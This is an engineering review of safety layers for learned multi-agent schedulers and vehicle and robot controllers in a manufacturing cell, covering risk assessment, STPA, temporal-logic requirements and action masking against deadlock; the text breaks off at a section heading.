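# Safety layers for learned multi-agent controllers in manufacturing: design, runtime monitoring and certification evidence

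## Learned control in a production cell and how it can cause harm

A production cell is a group of machines, robots and vehicles that work together on one family of parts. Running the cell means deciding, many times an hour, which part goes to which machine, which vehicle fetches it and how fast the robot moves. Engineers traditionally write rules for these decisions, such as "run the job with the earliest due date first". Over the past three decades, researchers have also trained software to make them, often by trial and error in simulation. This training produces a learned policy, a function (today usually a neural network) that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes.

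Nobody can confirm by reading through a neural network that it will never issue a dangerous command. Engineers who want to use one therefore add a safety wrapper, a set of components that remove bad actions from its choices, check it during operation or switch control to something simpler. The wrapper's requirements depend on where in the factory the network is used and what can go wrong there.

### The layers of factory control

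A factory has a stack of controllers, and the lower ones generally react faster and see less of the plant.

| Layer | What it decides | Typical reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling software | Which orders to release, which job runs on which machine | Minutes to hours |
| Cell controller | The order of moves inside one cell, which vehicle fetches which part | Seconds |
| Ordinary PLC | When each clamp, door and conveyor moves | Milliseconds |
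| Drives | The current and speed of each motor | A millisecond or less |
| Safety PLC, beside the others | Whether the machinery may move at all | Tens of milliseconds |

A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in an endless loop. The safety PLC is a separate device, or a separate part of the same one, that runs its logic redundantly and checks itself for faults. It reads emergency-stop buttons, light curtains and laser scanners, and it can make the drives cut torque to the motors whatever the scheduler has commanded.

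Learned policies today are mostly in the top two rows, though some experiments extend to robot motion. This leaves the emergency stop intact, which helps protect people near the robot. But a safety PLC normally has no information about jobs, buffers or due dates, so it cannot stop a scheduler from jamming the cell or spoiling a batch.

The potential for harm also depends on how much a learned output binds the layers below. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies scheduling systems by which component controls the schedule that reaches the floor. In a solver-led system, the network only advises a conventional optimiser, which can ignore it. In a model-led system, the network makes the choices, and the other components can at most check or veto them. Some systems split control. A network that is harmless in one factory can therefore determine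 the schedule in another. In the representative systems they examined, Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence of an independently built checker for the finished schedule.

### An example cell

The running example is a small cell with two machines, M1 and M2, and a buffer that holds one part. Some jobs visit M1 and then M2, while others visit them in the reverse order. A loading arm moves parts between the machines, the buffer and a handover point, and a person works at a bench beside the arm. Two vehicles, V1 and V2, bring raw parts and carry finished ones away. They share an aisle too narrow for them to pass each other.

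Four learned policies control the cell. A dispatcher picks the next job and its machine, an arm policy sets the arm's path and speed, and each vehicle has its own policy for when and where to move. An ordinary PLC carries out their commands, and a safety PLC can stop the arm and the vehicles.

### Policies, agents and the Markov decision process

An agent is one decision-maker in the cell, with its own observations and actions; the example has four. The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. For the dispatcher, a state in $S$ records what each machine holds, whether the buffer is full and where the vehicles are. An action in $A$ might be "send job 7 to M1". $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each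 next state, $r(s,a)$ is a number that rewards the action, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward the agent collects at step $k$ while it follows $\pi$.

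"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real cell satisfies this only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If a worn gripper drops parts and the state omits gripper wear, the model is wrong, and nothing proved from it is guaranteed to hold for the real cell.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each one's actions change what the others face. Engineers can then run the trained system with central or decentralised execution. Under central execution, one policy observes the whole cell and controls every agent. The number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so two vehicles with five options each already give 25. Under decentralised execution, each agent acts on its own observations, perhaps with a few messages from the others. This scales better, but V1 and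 V2 can each make a sensible local choice and meet head-on in the aisle.

Agents can be trained centrally and still make their own decisions in operation. Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) take this approach in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with one agent for each workstation of a simulated assembly line. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) instead use a single central agent to dispatch wafers across an entire simulated chip plant, partly because this avoids having to design coordination between agents.

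### What learned controllers have done so far

Jang, Klabjan and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Factory-wide Dynamic Scheduling*, built two simulators from production data of Intel's packaging and test factory. One covers 159 machines, 26 operations and 35 product types over a week, and the other covers 115 machines, 21 operations and 20 product types over three weeks. Each operation has an agent that decides whether a free machine should convert to another product. Conversions take time, and the model caps each machine's total conversion time per shift, so one bad decision can leave a machine idle for a long time. Another agent, the leader, observes the whole plant and sends each of the other agents an abstract goal, made up of three numbers, at the start of every shift.

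The team compared this system with two earlier learned schedulers that choose among human-made dispatching rules, running 100 simulated episodes per case. With high demand in the three-week scenario, the earlier schedulers' completion rates were 35.1% and 27.6% lower. In the one-week scenario, the gaps were 8.7% and 5.8%. The paper omits absolute figures because of Intel's confidentiality policy, so readers cannot tell whether the new system's own completion rate was good.

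The team's tests with components removed are more interesting for wrapper design. The system contains a hand-written rule that can override an agent. If an agent tries to convert a machine to a product for which no work is waiting, the rule switches the machine to the most urgent product instead, or leaves it alone. Compared with a plain version in which all agents share one reward, the system without this rule raised the completion rate by 7.5% and made tardiness about 7% worse. With the rule, the system raised the completion rate by 33.2% and cut tardiness by 84.1%, but it also made more than three times as many conversions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a few lines of ordinary logic around the learned agents. The leader's contribution looks doubtful, since agents with separate rewards and no leader gained 14.2% in completion rate, more than the same agents with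 a leader, though results varied a lot between runs.

The choice between central and decentralised execution matters more for vehicles, because they can hit things. Agrawal, Won and colleagues, in *To Centralize or Decentralize?*, trained both kinds of controller for three mobile robots on a simulated shop floor. They then varied processing times by up to 30%, froze one machine in its processing state and froze one robot. After about ten hours of training, the two controllers completed similar numbers of jobs in undisturbed runs. Under the disruptions, the central controller lost more throughput, but it was less sensitive to where the robots started and its training fluctuated less. The study covers one shop floor and one pair of failures, so it supports a fairly weak preference for decentralised control.

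Safety in that study means the number of collisions, which was low in both cases after extensive training. This count can mislead, because it fell among the poorly trained central policies when the disruptions began. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the fall to the broken robot, since a stopped robot has fewer collisions.

Much less evidence comes from real plants. The clearest numbers are in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested a learned scheduler in a commercial factory for elevator door headers. The plant has two parallel lines, each with a workcell of two robots and an assembly machine. The team trained the policy offline on historical logs and allowed no exploration on the shop floor. On one order of five workpieces, the learned schedule took 132.1 seconds and the robots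 used 178.7 kilojoules, compared with 178.7 seconds and 312.1 kilojoules under the plant's rule-based scheduler.

A 26% saving in time is large, but the trial covered a single order lasting about two minutes. The old schedule also left one line idle for a third of the time, so a better hand-written rule might have saved much of the same time. The trial shows that a learned schedule can run on real equipment, but it was too short to estimate how often such a schedule would fail over a year.

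Other studies address production processes but do not settle the question. *Practical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Photolithography Scheduler in Mass Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses a bottleneck step in display manufacturing. Liu and colleagues treat this as limited evidence of field use, but caution that operational use alone does not show that schedules are issued automatically. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) models a coating process with breakdowns and setup times, and leaves the comparison with human planners in real production to future work.

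### Four kinds of harm, and the disruptions behind them

A learned controller can do harm in ways that call for quite different protection.

The first harm is injury, which can happen when the arm strikes the person at the bench or a vehicle hits someone in the aisle. Equipment damage often has the same physical cause, as when the arm reaches into M1 while its door closes, but it can happen with nobody nearby. Deadlock involves no impact. Jobs or vehicles wait for one another in a circle, as when V1 and V2 are stopped facing each other in the aisle, and each command that led there may have been legal.

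The last kind is a breach of a process or quality limit. Zarifoglu, of the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes limits on how long wafers may wait between two process steps; exceeding them leads to yield loss, rework or scrap. In the example cell, a cleaned part that sits too long in the buffer would breach such a limit. Idle machines and late orders, which Intel's override rule addresses, cost money but belong to none of these four kinds.

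Many of these harms begin with a disruption, that is, a departure from planned operation. The ones that matter for the example cell are:

- M1 or M2 fails, perhaps with a half-finished part inside, or simply runs slow.
- The arm or a vehicle stops where it stands. A dead vehicle in the aisle also blocks the live one.
- A message arrives late or never, so that the dispatcher believes the buffer is empty when it is full.
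- A sensor gives a wrong reading.
- A pallet blocks the aisle.
- The person leaves the bench and enters the arm's workspace.
- A rush order or a new product changes the mix of jobs to something absent from training.

The three studies with detailed results cover this list unevenly. Jang and colleagues model breakdowns and maintenance, but for simplicity a breakdown takes effect only after the machine has finished its current lot, so it never leaves a part half-finished. Wan and colleagues simulate noisy processing times and robots that break down with a probability of up to 5%. None of the disturbance tests in the three studies includes a lost message or a person stepping into the robot's path, which are probably the two most important disturbances for the risk of injury.

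### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

Engineers treat injury separately from other harms and use separate terms for it. A safety function is a machine function whose failure immediately increases the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when the scanner detects a person inside the marked zone. A rule against filling the buffer when both machines are full is a safety function only if the jam itself endangers somebody.

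A safe state is one in which the hazard is absent. For the arm, this is usually standstill with torque off and brakes holding. A state that protects people may still be bad for the product. An arm that stops at once can leave a part waiting past its time limit, and a stopped vehicle blocks the aisle.

The performance level (PL), defined in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, grades how reliably a safety function must work, from a (lowest) to e. Designers set the required level according to how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The safety integrity level (SIL) serves the same purpose in the IEC 61508 family of standards, where machinery uses levels 1 to 3. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour and applies to the whole chain from sensor through logic to motor. A low collision count in a simulator cannot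 be converted into a PL or a SIL.

Wan and colleagues' method forces every action to satisfy a set of written constraints. This does not justify their claim that safety cages and hardware interlocks are unnecessary while the policy is still learning, because the mathematical guarantee covers only the constraints in the model. Those are chiefly machine capacity, the order of operations and the robots' motion limits, and none of them accounts for a person reaching past the bench or a failed encoder.

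### Why a penalty for unsafe behaviour gives no guarantee

The obvious way to make a learned policy safe is to subtract points for unsafe behaviour during training. With a cost $c(s,a)$ for each unsafe event and a weight $\lambda$, the reward becomes

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

Suppose V1 waits at the mouth of the aisle. Entering now instead of waiting earns a reward $g$ for faster delivery, but with probability $p$ it leads to a collision, which carries a penalty $\lambda$. The best policy under this reward enters whenever $g > \lambda p$, or equivalently $p < g/\lambda$. With the invented values $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1000$, V1 enters at any collision risk below one in a thousand. If it makes 500 crossings a day at a risk of one in two thousand, the cell has a collision about every four days. These collisions occur even though training has found the optimal policy for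 this reward.

A larger penalty lowers the threshold but does not remove it as long as $\lambda$ is finite. It also requires more precise estimates of $p$, even though the collisions used to estimate it become rarer in the training data. In practice, the vehicle may hardly enter the aisle.

A more careful version uses a constrained Markov decision process, which requires the policy to keep its expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below a threshold $d$. A common training method raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the cost is too high and lowers it otherwise. Because the limit applies to an average, it can still permit collisions. With a cost of 1 per collision and $d = 0.01$ per shift, an average of one collision per hundred shifts meets the limit, ignoring discounting. Setting $d = 0$ would rule out collisions in theory, but a learner only estimates $J_c$ from samples. After 10,000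 independent simulated shifts without a collision, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a true rate of about 3 in 10,000 in the simulator, and it does not bound the rate in the real cell.

Experiments support the same conclusion, though less decisively than the arithmetic. Wan and colleagues report that their comparison algorithms, including two designed for constrained problems, still produced violations in the simulated assembly task until the team added a mask that blocked invalid actions. However, the team was promoting a rival method, and it trained the algorithms for a limited time. Longer training might have reduced the violations further.

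What the person at the bench needs is a constraint that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues call such constraints instantaneous and note that designers often enforce them with mechanisms outside the policy, such as safety filters. Yeganeh and colleagues use both approaches for wafer corrosion. Their reward penalises the time a wafer spends in violation, which teaches the agent to avoid it, and a separate operator $C$ then restricts what the agent may actually do:

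$$\mu(a|s) = C(\pi(\cdot|s), s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\mu$ is the policy that runs. The penalty makes good behaviour likely, but only $C$ guarantees it, and only for the constraints written into $C$.

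## Deciding what the safety wrapper must guarantee

A hazard that nobody thought of stays uncontrolled even if the wrapper's software works perfectly. Conventional safety hardware has the same weakness. The research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA, 2017) notes that safety-related controls reduce risk only if designers defined the safety function correctly from the outset.

Engineers settle the requirements before they build the wrapper. For each hazard they identify, they estimate the risk and state a requirement that would prevent the hazard. They then record the assumptions behind the requirement and assign it to a control layer.

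### From a hazard to a required performance level

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, sets out how to assess risk. The designer first defines the machine's limits, which include the space it needs, its lifetime, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as somebody bypassing a guard. For the example cell, the limits should list the products and part weights that the dispatcher may accept, because engineers may later retrain it to handle others.

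The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the cell's life, including set-up, teaching, fault clearance and cleaning, when people often get closest to the arm. The first risk estimate assumes that the machine has no protective measures. If the risk is too high, the designer tries to remove the hazard by design. A wider aisle, for example, would let V1 and V2 pass each other without software having to keep them apart. The designer then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings and instructions only as a last resort. Each new safeguard needs a check for hazards it creates, since an arm that stops abruptly might drop its part.

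When a safeguard depends on a control system, ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph that turns three judgements into a required performance level:

- Severity is S1 if the injury normally heals and S2 if it is irreversible or fatal.
- Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise it is F1.
- Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under specific conditions and P2 if escape is scarcely possible.

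| Severity and exposure | P1 | P2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1, F1 | a | b |
| S1, F2 | b | c |
| S2, F1 | c | d |
| S2, F2 | d | e |

Suppose the person at the bench reaches into the arm's workspace for a few seconds every 20 minutes (F1). The arm could cause permanent injury (S2) and moves too fast to dodge (P2), so the required level is PL d. If the learned dispatcher later sends more work through the bench and the interval falls to ten minutes, exposure becomes F2 and the requirement rises to PL e, even though the arm has not changed. The designer has to cap the rate at which the dispatcher sends work to the bench, or design for PL e from the start.

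Learned behaviour does not count towards "avoidance". IFA advises designers to count only physical means of escape, because control components can fail, so an arm policy that has learned to slow down near people does not justify P1. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the standard's latest revision, lists three factors, any one of which justifies P2: a hazard that arises too quickly, too little space to get away, and a hazard that is hard to perceive.

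Designers may lower the required level by one step if the hazardous event is unlikely. IFA gives reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines as possible grounds. DGUV explains that, under the 2023 edition, designers treat the event as likely by default and must justify and document any reduction. A newly trained policy has no accident history, so a reduction would be hard to defend for the arm.

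The graph is coarse, and two competent assessors could reach different levels for the same hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the latest edition of ISO 13849-1, includes it as guidance only. A standard for the type of machine may already set the level.

The designer next writes a safety requirements specification. For the arm, this records what triggers the stop, how quickly the arm must come to a standstill, which operating modes the function is active in, what happens if the power fails, and when the arm may restart. It also records how often the designer expects the function to act.

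The scope of each function matters because the dangerous failure rates of all the parts in the chain add up. IFA recommends including only the movements that endanger a person at that person's location. If a single function stopped the arm and both vehicles whenever somebody reached past the bench, the calculation would have to include the vehicles' drives, and the function might fail to reach PL d without making the person any safer.

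### Harm without a failed component

The risk graph rates known hazards but gives little help in finding those that arise between controllers. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) motivates the method with accidents in which every component worked as designed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs reported touchdown. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. These signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

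An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then invert each state into a constraint. "Two vehicles are in the aisle" becomes "the aisle never holds more than one vehicle".
2. Draw the control structure, which shows every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Look for the reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

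For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities. A necessary command may be missing, an unsafe one may be present, a command may come at the wrong time, or it may last too long or end too soon. Applied to V1's command to enter the aisle, they give the following cases:

- V1 never enters and blocks the handover point.
- V1 enters while V2 is inside.
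- V1 enters just before V2 has cleared the far end.
- V1 stops halfway and closes the aisle to everyone.

The fourth step often leads to the controller's process model, its stored picture of the equipment it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that the lander was lost because the false signal changed the stored state to "on the ground", which led to the shutdown command. V1 could likewise enter an occupied aisle because a message from V2 arrived late.

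The two vehicles can also meet when every message is on time. Suppose each follows the rule "enter only if the aisle is empty" and they arrive at opposite ends at the same time. Both correctly observe an empty aisle, and both enter. Neither has broken its rule, and no test of one vehicle alone would reveal the problem. The requirement has to apply to the pair, and some component needs the authority to grant the aisle to one of them. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the control structure can be enough to expose such a gap, for instance where two controllers can send conflicting commands and nothing can resolve them.

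Learned policies make the fourth step harder because a neural network often has no explicit process model for the analyst to examine. A cautious analyst assumes that the policy may send any command its interface accepts, at any time. This assumption produces a longer list of unsafe commands, but the list remains valid after retraining as long as the interface stays the same.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and the handbook cites workshop presentations without giving figures, so the claim needs independent support. They also acknowledge that a control structure does not usually represent physical proximity, which matters a lot in a cell where an arm, two vehicles and a person share the floor. STPA does not produce a performance level either. It makes sense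 to analyse the spaces and tasks with ISO 12100 and the commands with STPA.

### Six hazards of the example cell

The table applies both methods to the example cell, with invented numbers.

| Hazard | Required property | Responsible layer | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The arm strikes the person from the bench | When a person comes within 1.5 m, the arm stops within 0.5 s and stays still while they remain | Safety PLC, with laser scanner and drives | The stopping time holds for the heaviest part, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
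| A vehicle hits a person in the aisle | The vehicle stops before it reaches anyone in its path | The vehicle's own safety scanner, safety logic and brakes | The floor is dry and the load is within its limit |
| M1's door closes on the arm | The door never moves while the arm is inside M1 | Interlock in the ordinary PLC | The position sensors on the door and arm read correctly |
| V1 and V2 enter the aisle from opposite ends, each having found it empty | The aisle never holds more than one vehicle | Shield in the cell controller, which grants the aisle to one vehicle at a time | Position data is current, and a vehicle that loses contact keeps its claim to the aisle |
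| M1 and M2 each hold a part that needs the other machine next, and the buffer is full | At least one unfinished part can always move on | Action mask on the dispatcher | The dispatcher's records match the parts in the cell |
| A cleaned part waits too long in the buffer | The part leaves within 10 minutes | Action mask on the dispatcher | The next machine does not fail or exceed its longest planned cycle |

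Each requirement goes to the simplest layer that has the necessary information and can act in time. The stops that protect people are safety functions and need a performance level. The door interlock is not a safety function unless a person can also reach into M1, because its failure would otherwise crush a gripper but injure nobody. The shield for the aisle can run on ordinary hardware as long as the vehicles' scanners protect anyone who walks there. If the plant removed those scanners and relied on the shield to keep vehicles away from pedestrians, the shield would become a safety function.

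Each assumption should be specific enough that a test could disprove it. For example, a technician can measure whether "a vehicle carrying up to 200 kg brakes from 1.2 m/s to standstill within 0.9 m on the aisle floor", but "the floor is in good condition" is too vague to check. Each entry should also list the requirement that depends on the assumption, the evidence for it and the changes that would invalidate it.

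Suppose the arm's stopping time comes from tests with parts of up to 5 kg, and the dispatcher accepts an order for 8 kg parts. The arm may now stop too late, even if every component works correctly. The dispatcher's list of permitted products therefore belongs among the assumptions behind a safety function, although the dispatcher never moves the arm. Assumptions that can change during production also need a runtime monitor.

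### Keeping the protection of people independent of the policy

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three relations between AI and safety functions. The AI can perform part of the safety function, conventional safety functions can protect people from equipment that the AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design and develop the safety function.

In the table, conventional functions protect people. The main alternative is to have the learned policy provide some of that protection. IFA lists a robot evading a person who enters its danger zone as an example of a safety function. If the learned policy steered the arm around the person and nothing else stopped the arm, the policy would be performing a safety function.

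This is appealing because an arm that stops whenever somebody reaches past the bench loses production time, and some machines cannot stop without creating another danger. But the manufacturer would have to show that a neural network achieves PL d or e. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard contains no specific requirements for AI. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. Since the arm in the example can stop safely, the conventional choice is much easier to defend. It also lets engineers retrain the policy without redesigning the stop, as long as the recorded assumptions still hold.

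The policy can still affect safety under this choice. TR 5469 gives an example classification in which levels A and B cover AI inside a safety system and AI used to develop one. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. The arm policy probably belongs in level C, which is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act.

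Retraining a controller can indirectly undermine a safety function by increasing how often it is needed. ISO 13849-1 allows an architecture called Category 2, in which test equipment periodically checks a single working channel. DGUV explains that these tests must generally happen at least 100 times as often as demands on the safety function, unless the test runs immediately on demand and still prevents the hazard. Suppose the designers expect one stop per hour and test 100 times per hour. After retraining, the arm takes a shorter path near the bench and triggers ten stops per hour. The ratio of tests to demands falls from 100 to 10, so the safety function no longer meets a condition of its design, even though the safety PLC is unchanged.

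For the conventional choice to hold in the example cell, the protection has to be independent of the learned policies in several respects:

- The scanner reports directly to the safety PLC. If a neural network interpreted camera images to decide whether a person was present, it would be part of the safety function.
- No learned component can change the safety program, the protected zones or the speed limits.
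- No learned component can suspend protection. Muting, for example, temporarily disables a safeguard so that material can pass. If the dispatcher could start muting by announcing a delivery, one false announcement would expose the person to the arm. The choice of operating mode needs the same care, because DGUV notes that mode selection is itself a safety function if it switches other safety functions on or off.
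- The safety PLC can remove torque whatever command the drives receive, and the protected distance allows for the highest speed and load that the policy could command.
- A shared cause, such as a power failure or an overheated cabinet, leads to a stop even if it disables both the policy and the safety PLC.

The safety wrapper can be connected to the policy by a network cable and still be independent of it, provided the cable only carries status information to the policy. A safety PLC that accepts zone settings from the policy is not independent, even if it runs on separate hardware, because the policy can change the zones that the PLC enforces.

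### Requirements that a parked cell cannot satisfy

Software can enforce or check a requirement only if its meaning is exact. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something bad never happens. Any violation by the cell occurs within a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can disprove it, since the good event might still come. "Safety" is a purely technical term here, so "the buffer never holds two parts" is a safety property even if nobody could get hurt.

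Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such properties over a sequence of discrete steps. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step". Let $in_1$ and $in_2$ be true while V1 and V2 occupy the aisle. The requirement that they never occupy it together is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(in_1 \wedge in_2)$$

The definition of $in_1$ matters as much as the formula. A moving vehicle cannot stop instantly, so $in_1$ should become true at the last point where V1 could still stop outside the aisle, and stay true until all of V1 has left the aisle.

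Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time limits. Let $d$ be the distance in metres between the person and the arm, $v$ the arm's speed in metres per second, and $T$ the length of the shift in seconds. The requirement for the arm becomes

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(d < 1.5 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,0.5]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 0.01)\right)$$

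Whenever the person is closer than 1.5 m, the arm must be practically still within half a second and remain so for at least two seconds. While the person remains that close, these periods overlap, so the arm stays still. Without the inner $\mathbf{G}$, an arm that paused for an instant and then moved again would comply. The formula is a safety property even though it contains $\mathbf{F}$, because its time limits make any violation visible within seconds.

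Both formulas are incomplete as a specification. A cell that never moves satisfies them, since its vehicles stay outside the aisle and its arm's speed is always zero. A shield computed from these formulas alone could therefore block every movement, and its correctness proof would still be valid.

Adding a liveness property does not necessarily help. Consider "whenever V1 requests the aisle, it eventually enters":

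$$\mathbf{G}\,(request_1 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\, in_1)$$

If V1's own policy issues the requests, a parked vehicle still complies by never making one. The trigger has to be an event that the controllers cannot suppress, such as the arrival of a customer order, and the result has to be something the plant's operators want, such as the finished part leaving the cell. A cell whose vehicles stay parked then fails the requirement once an order arrives. "Eventually" sets no limit on the delay, so in practice engineers replace it with a deadline, which they can test.

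No controller can meet a deadline if M1 breaks down for a day. Engineers therefore require the part to leave within an hour only if the assumptions hold. This creates another loophole, because a controller can satisfy the requirement by making an assumption false. If one assumption is "the aisle is clear", V1 can park in the aisle and the deadline no longer applies. "No foreign object blocks the aisle" is a better assumption, because neither vehicle can make it false by parking there.

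Progress requirements also help protect people. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions and to consider early whether each function is practical in daily use. If the arm stops every time the person shifts position at the bench, somebody will probably bypass the scanner.

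## Restricting scheduling actions and preventing deadlock

The dispatcher's action mask must keep at least one unfinished part able to move on by removing inadmissible actions before the policy selects an action. Removing them takes a few lines of code, but deciding which actions to remove is much harder because a series of legal moves can still jam the cell.

### How masking works

Suppose the dispatcher has three options: start job 7 on M1, start job 8 on M2, or wait. Its network gives them scores $z$ of 2, 1 and 0, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

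$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The result is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now M1 fails. Masking takes three steps:

1. Compute the admissible set from the current state of the cell. Here it contains "start job 8 on M2" and "wait".
2. Set the probability of every other action to zero. This leaves 0.24 and 0.09.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This gives 0.73 and 0.27.

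Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a|s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_b \varphi(s,b)\,\pi(b|s)}$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Every action it accepts must also lead to a state in which it can accept at least one further action. Many scheduling masks omit this last condition.

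If no action is admissible, the formula divides by zero, so designers usually keep "wait" available at all times. The mask is then never empty, even when the cell is deadlocked, so checking for an empty mask will not detect deadlock.

The mask also matters during training. Some algorithms learn a value for each action and look up the best value in the next state. They have to skip masked actions in that lookup, or they will count options the policy can never use. Training also does not teach a policy to lower its score for an action that the mask always removes. If somebody later switches the mask off to save computing time, the policy may well choose that action.

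### Replacement and projection

The main alternatives let the policy choose freely and correct the choice afterwards. Replacement swaps an inadmissible action for an admissible one, which may be chosen at random or be a fixed fail-safe action. Projection executes the admissible action closest to the one the policy chose. If the arm policy commands 0.8 m/s and the limit is 0.5 m/s, projection sends 0.5 m/s. For a dispatcher, "closest" often has no clear meaning, since "start job 8 on M2" is no nearer to "start job 7 on M1" than "wait" is.

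Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. No safety violations occurred with any of the methods, while unprotected agents still violated the limits after training converged. Replacement had the highest average reward and intervened least. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution.

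This ranking is weak evidence about dispatching. Both tasks involve balancing a moving body, mostly with continuous commands, for which the team had to devise its own restricted form of masking. For choices among separate options, they describe masking as easy to implement and say it performs well. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

Later work by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, clarifies how projection can slow learning through an effect called action aliasing. With a limit of 0.5 m/s, for example, commands of 0.6 and 2.0 m/s produce the same movement and reward, so the policy cannot learn that the first was nearly right. The paper compares treating the projection as part of the environment with passing the learning signal back through the projection into the network. Under mild assumptions,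 the best achievable values are the same for both approaches. Aliasing does more damage in the second, because the projection cancels the part of the signal that would push the command back towards the limit. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. With suitable remedies, the second approach matched or beat the first in a range of the paper's tests.

In the example cell, masking therefore suits the dispatcher, and projection is an option for the arm's speed.

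### Masks for several agents

Two agents can each choose an admissible action and still conflict, for example by claiming the same job. Ali and colleagues handle this with a sequential check on their simulated assembly line. If the combined choice is infeasible, the software copies the current state and picks an agent at random. It applies that agent's choice to the copy, without advancing time, and recomputes the mask for the next agent so that it can't choose a task the first has claimed. The team acknowledges that this check has to be central even though the agents decide separately.

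Their mask has seven rules. An agent may not assign a task that is finished or already running, that would miss its deadline, or whose predecessors are incomplete. The workstation must have capacity for the task and storage space for its materials, and the factory must have those materials in stock.

In their comparison, a masked agent found the optimal schedule within 400 training episodes, while an agent penalised only for infeasible actions did not converge to it. Splitting the masked controller into one agent per workstation cut training time from about 21 to 11 minutes on the smallest line, and by a factor of about four on two larger ones. The paper's claim of a nearly tenfold reduction compared with a centralised framework holds only if the centralised controller also uses a different, slower learning algorithm.

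None of the seven rules checks whether the remaining tasks can still finish. The deadline rule can block the line, because the mask permanently excludes any task that is too late to meet its deadline, and every task that depends on it then waits forever. This problem does not appear in the published example because every deadline equals the 20-step length of the simulation. The tests also included no breakdowns.

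### How legal moves lead to a deadlock

In the example cell, job A goes from M1 to M2, and job B goes from M2 to M1. When an operation ends, the part stays on its machine until the next resource it needs is free. *Scheduling of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Place-Timed Petri Nets* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same rule. We assume that only raw and finished parts may lie at the handover point.

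Both machines are free, so a mask that checks immediate feasibility lets part A start on M1 and part B on M2. When both first operations have finished, each part needs the machine that the other occupies. The arm resolves this by moving A to the buffer, B to M1, and then A to M2.

If the buffer fails, the same arrangement of parts is a deadlock. Neither part can leave its machine, and a technician has to clear the cell by hand unless the cell has a recovery routine. If the buffer has already failed before B starts, the mask still permits the start because M2 is free and B's raw part is ready. This is the harmful decision, but the cell runs normally until the first operations finish, and by then the mask has no useful action left to permit.

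The mask therefore requires identifying the states from which every job can still finish. A shield can identify them by checking several steps ahead, but manufacturing engineers also have two older methods, supervisory control theory and Petri nets.

### Supervisory control theory

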